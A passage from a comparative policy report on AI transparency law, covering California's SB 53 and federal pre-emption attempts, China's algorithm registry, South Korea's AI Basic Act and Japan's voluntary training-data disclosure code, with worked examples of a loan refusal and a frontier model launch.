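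*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and checks what they say. The report concedes that California still has to get enough information about serious incidents and strengthen independent evaluation. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, though the companies would be unlikely to ask for the criticisms it makes. So far the checking is less developed than the trust, because SB 53 gives no official the power to inspect or test a model, and the legislature removed the audits that would have let someone else do so.

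Private plaintiffs can do little to fill this gap. SB 53 gives them no express right to sue, except for employees who suffer retaliation, and they cannot collect its penalties. Someone harmed by a model would need to sue under another law, perhaps using the company's framework as evidence of the care it had promised to take.

Bonta and a state senator have proposed a stricter bill that would slow AI development as well as manage its risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

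### Washington's attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants one light national standard instead of many state laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that goal (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). But a president cannot repeal a state law by order. Overriding a state law, known as pre-emption, requires an act of Congress or a federal agency using powers Congress has given it.

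The Federal Communications Commission suggested in September 2025 that it might have the power to pre-empt state AI laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed this, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, Cooley reports.

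These efforts had not displaced SB 53 by November 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues published their advice on implementing it. Meanwhile, more states have passed similar laws, with Illinois the third to enact one according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026). Three similar laws are a nuisance but not a serious obstacle for a large developer, because it can use much of the same framework to comply with all three. The case for a single national law would be stronger if the states' requirements began to conflict.

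Congress also has a transparency bill. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would establish federal oversight of the most advanced AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026). Its full name refers to independent evaluation, which California dropped. Unless both houses pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

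Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow federal rules on reporting incidents instead of California's, provided that the federal rules are substantially equivalent or stricter. Congress would not have to meet that condition and could override the state laws with a weaker duty or none.

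## China, South Korea and Japan: three forms of transparency rule

California and New York let developers write their own safety promises and then enforce them by law, but China gives companies less freedom. Since 2022 it has required many online services to describe their algorithms to the state, which publishes part of what it receives. Since January 2026, South Korea has required companies to explain the results of important AI systems as far as the technology allows. Japan relies on a voluntary code that asks companies to follow each principle or explain publicly why they don't.

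### China: a public summary and a confidential file

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. They apply to services that use algorithms to provide information to people in mainland China, for instance by recommending videos, filtering search results or assigning orders to delivery riders. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) is an English translation of the rules.

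Article 16 requires a service to tell users clearly about its algorithm and to publish the algorithm's "basic principles, purposes and motives" and main mechanisms. Article 17 requires the service to let users turn off recommendations, or at least those based on their personal characteristics, and delete the tags it uses to target them. An earlier draft also banned "discriminatory or biased user tags", but Toner and colleagues note that the final version dropped this wording.

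A user can benefit from turning off algorithmic recommendations without understanding the algorithm. Someone who sees too many adverts for payday loans, for example, doesn't need to know why the app chose them. CSIS's 2022 Chinese commentary *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河* describes the option as a global precedent but also considers the difficulties of implementing it.

Companies must also file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if their services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning that they can influence what people think or get them to act together. Within ten working days of launch, the company must submit its name, the type of algorithm, the area of use, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to publish. If the documents are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to register the algorithm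 and issue a number. The company must display this number on its website or app, with a link to the published information.

The CAC published its first 30 entries in August 2022, including one for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. The entry included the names of the company and product, the type of algorithm, and a statement that the algorithm recommends products based on people's browsing and search history. It did not show how much a search counts compared with a purchase, or whether Taobao favours sellers who pay it more.

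The state can find out much more, because it receives the self-assessment report and can inspect a service and demand technical help and data. Officials must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential. The EU's documentation form for general-purpose models divides information in a similar way.

However, a company has to file with the Chinese registry because its service might influence public opinion, and Article 6 requires all covered services to uphold "mainstream value orientations". The registry is not designed mainly to help people contest decisions. A bank probably does not have to file its scoring model, even though the model can affect someone's life much more than a video feed can.

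A company that breaks the notice, explanation or filing rules normally gets a warning and a deadline to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, it can face a small fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). In those cases the regulator must also order it to temporarily suspend updates, which would hurt a news or video app far more than the fine.

### An express right to an explanation

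Article 17 of the 2022 rules also requires a service to give an explanation when its algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests. Since November 2021, Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law has given people the right to ask a company to explain an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests, and to refuse a decision made by automated means alone. It also bans companies from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices.

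The Chinese law states this right to an explanation explicitly, whereas the CJEU had to infer one from the GDPR. However, neither Article 24 nor the 2022 rules specify what an explanation must contain. A bank could tell an applicant that her overall credit assessment was too low, and she would have to persuade a regulator or court that this was not an explanation. CK had the same problem in Austria until the CJEU set a standard.

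The Personal Information Protection Law allows much larger fines than the algorithm rules, up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual turnover in serious cases. The best-known fine involving the law, 8.026 billion yuan against the ride-hailing company Didi in July 2022, had little to do with explanations. The CAC imposed it under this and two other laws, mainly because Didi had collected personal data unlawfully.

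Chinese regulators often enforce rules on algorithms through campaigns. From November 2024 to February 2025, the CAC and other agencies had platforms check their own algorithms for problems such as manipulated trending lists, different prices for different customers and unsafe deadlines for delivery riders. A campaign can change the conduct of many companies within months, without waiting for complaints, but it does not tell an individual customer why she got her result.

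### Generative models and labels

Later Chinese rules extended the filing duty to generative AI by referring back to the 2022 rules, according to Asia Growth Partners' *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative service able to influence opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and complete the filing. Officials can also require them to explain the source, size and type of their training data.

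The assessment covers what a model will write as much as how it works. Under technical requirements from 2024, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers had to be acceptable. Violating "core socialist values" was one ground for rejecting an answer. Companies generally complete the procedure before launch, so it works much like a licence. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing warned a company that had offered access to ChatGPT without an assessment or a filing.

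The CAC's public list of generative services had more than 300 entries by early 2025. Each entry gives the model's name, the company and the filing date, but does not describe the model or its training data. The public therefore learns even less from these entries than from the one for Taobao's algorithm.

The public benefits more from the rules on labels. Article 9 of the 2022 rules required services to label unmarked synthetic content before spreading it further. Since 1 September 2025, more detailed rules have required providers to add a label people can see or hear and to include information about the content's origin in the file. Platforms must check for this information and label the content themselves if its creator has not. The EU's similar duties for providers and deployers began to apply in August 2026.

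### South Korea: an explanation within limits

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the law sets transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for the most advanced models, and wider duties for high-impact systems. A system is high-impact if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, drinking water, hiring, loan decisions and the assessment of schoolchildren.

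In South Korea, a company that offers a high-impact system must prepare and carry out a plan to explain the system's final results and the main criteria behind them, and to give an overview of the training data. It has to do so only "within technically feasible limits", in the translation in Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. The company must also manage risks, protect users, have people supervise the system and keep records of these measures. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that companies must make efforts to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before building it into a product.

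South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT drafted a decree in autumn 2025 detailing the requirements of the AI Framework Act. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft would require companies to publish on their websites the main points of their risk management plan and methods of explanation, their measures to protect users, and the name and contact details of the person supervising the system. Visitors could learn how a company explains its system's results, but not why the system produced a particular result.

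Both civil society groups and companies criticised the draft. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", partly because they thought the definition of high-impact AI was too narrow, while companies feared for their competitiveness. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, objected to the transparency duties and to how the ministry would decide which systems are high-impact.

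According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the ministry can investigate suspected breaches, including in response to complaints. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. If a company neglects its explanation plan, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem and can fine it only if it disobeys. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the duty to explain depends mostly on advice and voluntary compliance until late January 2027 at the earliest.

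The Act also does not guarantee an explanation to the people affected by an AI system's decisions. Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, pointed out that the "users" protected by the Act include the hospitals and financial companies that use AI systems, but not the patients and borrowers whom the systems assess. A software supplier could therefore explain its credit model to a bank without anyone explaining a loan refusal to the applicant.

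South Korea's older laws give people better rights over automated decisions. Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision, and refuse the decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties. Companies must also publish their criteria and procedures for these decisions. A more specific law, Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act, has applied to credit since August 2020. It lets people ask a financial company whether it assessed them automatically, and ask for the result, the main criteria and an outline of the information used. They can then submit information in their favour, have errors corrected and ask for a new calculation.

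### Is "technically feasible" an escape?

For language models, some such limit is realistic, because no company can yet give a complete account of every answer.

But the three parts of a Korean explanation plan differ in difficulty. A developer that has kept records can always give an overview of its training data, and anyone can report the system's result. Only identifying the main criteria behind that result depends much on the state of interpretability research, and even then a company can often get good evidence by rerunning the decision.

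The feasibility limit is more open to abuse where a company could have used a simpler model. The Act can be read to make feasibility depend either on the model a lender already has or on what the lender could have done when it designed the system. Under the first reading, a lender that chose 300 decision trees over a points table owes its customers less explanation because its model is more opaque. The second would require the lender to show why a readable model was not good enough, and only that reading gives companies a reason to avoid unnecessary opacity.

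The CFPB's withdrawn guidance was stricter than either reading, because it told lenders not to use models they could not explain. South Korea's Credit Information Act also gives borrowers the main criteria without an express exception for technical difficulty. This suggests the exception is not needed for loans.

The company first judges what is feasible, and the ministry is unlikely to examine that judgment unless someone complains. A short written record of which methods the company tried and why they failed would make the feasibility limit much harder to misuse, and the Act already requires companies to document their safety measures. The limit is a sensible concession for language models, but without such a record it could easily become an excuse in lending and hiring, where companies can often choose interpretable models.

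### Japan: comply or explain

Japan's AI Promotion Act has been fully in force since September 2025 and contains no penalties. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) counts 28 articles, of which only Article 7 is really addressed to companies. Under that article, companies should try to make active use of AI and must cooperate with government policy. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and gives companies guidance. According to press reports the firm cites, the government may also name the companies involved.

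Non-binding documents provide the details. A government guideline of December 2025 advises companies to be able to explain, within reasonable limits, their systems' outputs and the sources of their training data. It also advises them to tell users what a system can't do and how far to trust it. 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), the communications and economy ministries' guidelines for businesses, gives more practical advice in separate parts for developers, providers and users of AI. Japan led the G7 process that produced the Hiroshima code, and its own guidelines draw on that code.

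The most specific Japanese rules on transparency concern training data and copyright. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026) reports that the government adopted a legally non-binding code for generative AI on 25 August 2026. The code also covers foreign companies whose services people in Japan can use. The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* sets out three principles.

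| Principle | What the company should do | Who can ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish an outline of its models, training data, web crawlers and measures to protect copyright | Nobody has to ask |
| 2 | Say whether its training data included a particular web address | Rights holders who are in legal proceedings or preparing them, and their lawyers |
| 3 | Say whether its training data included a web address with content like something the model produced | The user who produced it |

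The second and third principles go further than the EU's training summary, which lists websites but not pages. In Japan, a novelist could ask about the page that carries her story if she were preparing to sue. She would have to give the page's address, state her purpose and promise not to use the answer for anything else. If someone had copied the story to another site, she would have to find that address herself, because the code does not let her ask whether the work itself was in the training data. A user who asks under Principle 3 must submit the prompt and the output, and promise not to use the answer in a legal dispute.

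A company that accepts the code may decline to follow any principle if it explains why. It cannot simply say that it has no procedure for answering requests; it must also say when it expects to have one. Pointing to a contract or terms of service that rule out an answer is not enough either. But a company that gives grounds for saying an answer is technically impossible has explained itself adequately. Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan's AI code puts 'explain' to the test*, thought the final version gave more substance to what it means to "explain".

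The Cabinet Office checks only that the company is in business and has published the required information at the address it gave, according to its filing form, *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コードの受入れに係る届出様式*. It then adds the company to a public list without judging the explanations.

### The first explanations

Five companies filed with the Cabinet Office on 26 October 2026, the first day it accepted filings (春夏冬, 2026, *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*). They included Google, the Japanese AI company ABEJA and SB Intuitions, which develops the Sarashina3 models.

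All three published information under the first principle, but they differed on requests about particular web addresses. SB Intuitions agreed to answer them as far as it considers reasonable, given the records it has kept. It published a policy for handling them and set up a request form. ABEJA declined because it does not hold the addresses its training data came from, and told people to search the public parts of its data.

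Google also declined. It said that a model is not a database and does not store the original pages or their addresses, and that no existing system can reliably tell outsiders whether a given address was used in training. It added that answers could reveal trade secrets or information that matters for safety.

The first reason is true but does not answer the question. Requests under the code concern what was in the training data, not what is stored in the model, and a company could look that up in its records without understanding the model. The second reason is better. Companies filter what their crawlers collect, so a page that Google copied might never have reached the model, and Google handles far more data than SB Intuitions. But the code's own example of a request is only about whether a crawler covered the website's domain, or whether the domain was in data from a supplier, which should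 be much easier to answer. Google also did not say when it might have a system, although under the code companies that merely lack one should give a date.

Google can reply that the code accepts technical impossibility as an explanation, and nobody is responsible for checking whether compliance is really impossible. Japan's code therefore has the same weakness as South Korea's limit. However, Google had to publish its reasons, which anyone can compare with SB Intuitions' promise, whereas a Korean company can decide that an explanation is not feasible without telling the public why.

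Japan borrowed the comply-or-explain approach from corporate governance, where investors can take their money elsewhere if an explanation does not convince them. An illustrator has no such power over an AI developer. Business customers have more, and some commenters on the draft hoped that companies would use the disclosures when choosing a supplier. 内閣府's *パブリックコメントで寄せられた主な意見* (2026) summarises the 2,161 comments. Some commenters argued that the code should be mandatory, or that the government should start work on a law if a certain number of companies ignored it.

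Others thought the code already went too far. Eleven Japanese companies, led by ABEJA, objected that it did not fit the EU AI Act or the G7's reporting framework, and pointed out that the AI Act has nothing like the code's second and third principles (古川, 2026, *「生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）」に関する見解*). ABEJA still filed on the first day. Filing places little burden on a company, because it may decline the principles it dislikes. The software industry group BSA welcomed a later draft because it covered fewer companies and stated clearly that the code was not binding and did not force anyone to reveal trade secrets (BSA, 2026, *「生成 AI の適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（修文案）」に関する意見*).

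Five filings on the first day are too few to judge the code by, and the Cabinet Office expected delays in adding companies to the list. The government says it may revise the code based on how companies respond. In its July 2026 AI plan, it also promises to review the AI Promotion Act continuously.

### The same loan refusal in three countries

Suppose that an online bank's software refuses a woman's application for a loan, and no employee looks at it.

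In China, an applicant can ask a bank to explain its decision under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law. She can also refuse to accept a decision made by software alone, which should at least get a person to look at her application. It is unclear how much the bank must tell her, and the algorithm registry probably won't help.

In South Korea, a bank customer whose credit is assessed by software can ask for the result, the main criteria and an outline of the information used. She can also have mistakes corrected and the result recalculated. Most of these rights come from the Credit Information Act rather than the new AI Basic Act. The AI Basic Act may help her indirectly if the bank bought its software from a supplier that has to explain how the software reaches its results.

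In Japan, the AI Promotion Act gives an applicant no right to reasons when a bank refuses her credit. The code on generative AI does not cover the bank's software, because it excludes systems that almost always produce only statistics or inferences for use in decisions. Japan's data protection law has no equivalent of the Chinese and Korean rights to an explanation. In its guidelines, the financial supervisor asks banks to explain refusals as far as they can, but applicants cannot insist on an explanation. The applicant can ask a credit bureau for her file, and one bureau, CIC, has sold consumers their score with the main reasons for it since November 2024. Those reasons may differ from the bank's reasons for refusing her.

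### The same new language model

Suppose an American developer wants to offer a new language model to the public in all three countries. It trained the model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold at which South Korea's safety duties begin, according to Cooley. California uses the same threshold.

| | What the developer must do | What the state receives | What the public can see |
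|---|---|---|---|
| China | Undergo a security assessment, file, and label the output | The assessment, and details of the training data on request | Names, a filing date and labels |
| South Korea | Disclose that users are dealing with AI, mark the output, and manage the model's risks | The results of its risk management | Notices and labels |
| Japan | Cooperate with government policy | Whatever it supplies if the government investigates | Whatever it publishes under the voluntary code |

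Of the three countries, China has the most control over whether the model reaches the public, and its officials can learn a lot about the training data. Chinese users learn little except that the state has accepted the filing. The Korean ministry receives information about risks but has no general duty to pass it on.

In Japan, the developer could launch the model without telling the public anything about how it was trained. If it accepted the code and followed all three principles, Japanese users and rights holders could learn more about its training data than people in the other two countries. Some disclosure may become compulsory. Rijo (2026), in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*, reports on draft rules under Japan's privacy law for companies that share personal data to train AI without people's consent. These companies would have to announce each deal on a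 public web page that names both parties. A person could then find out which companies had exchanged such data, but not whether her own data were included or what the model had learned from them.
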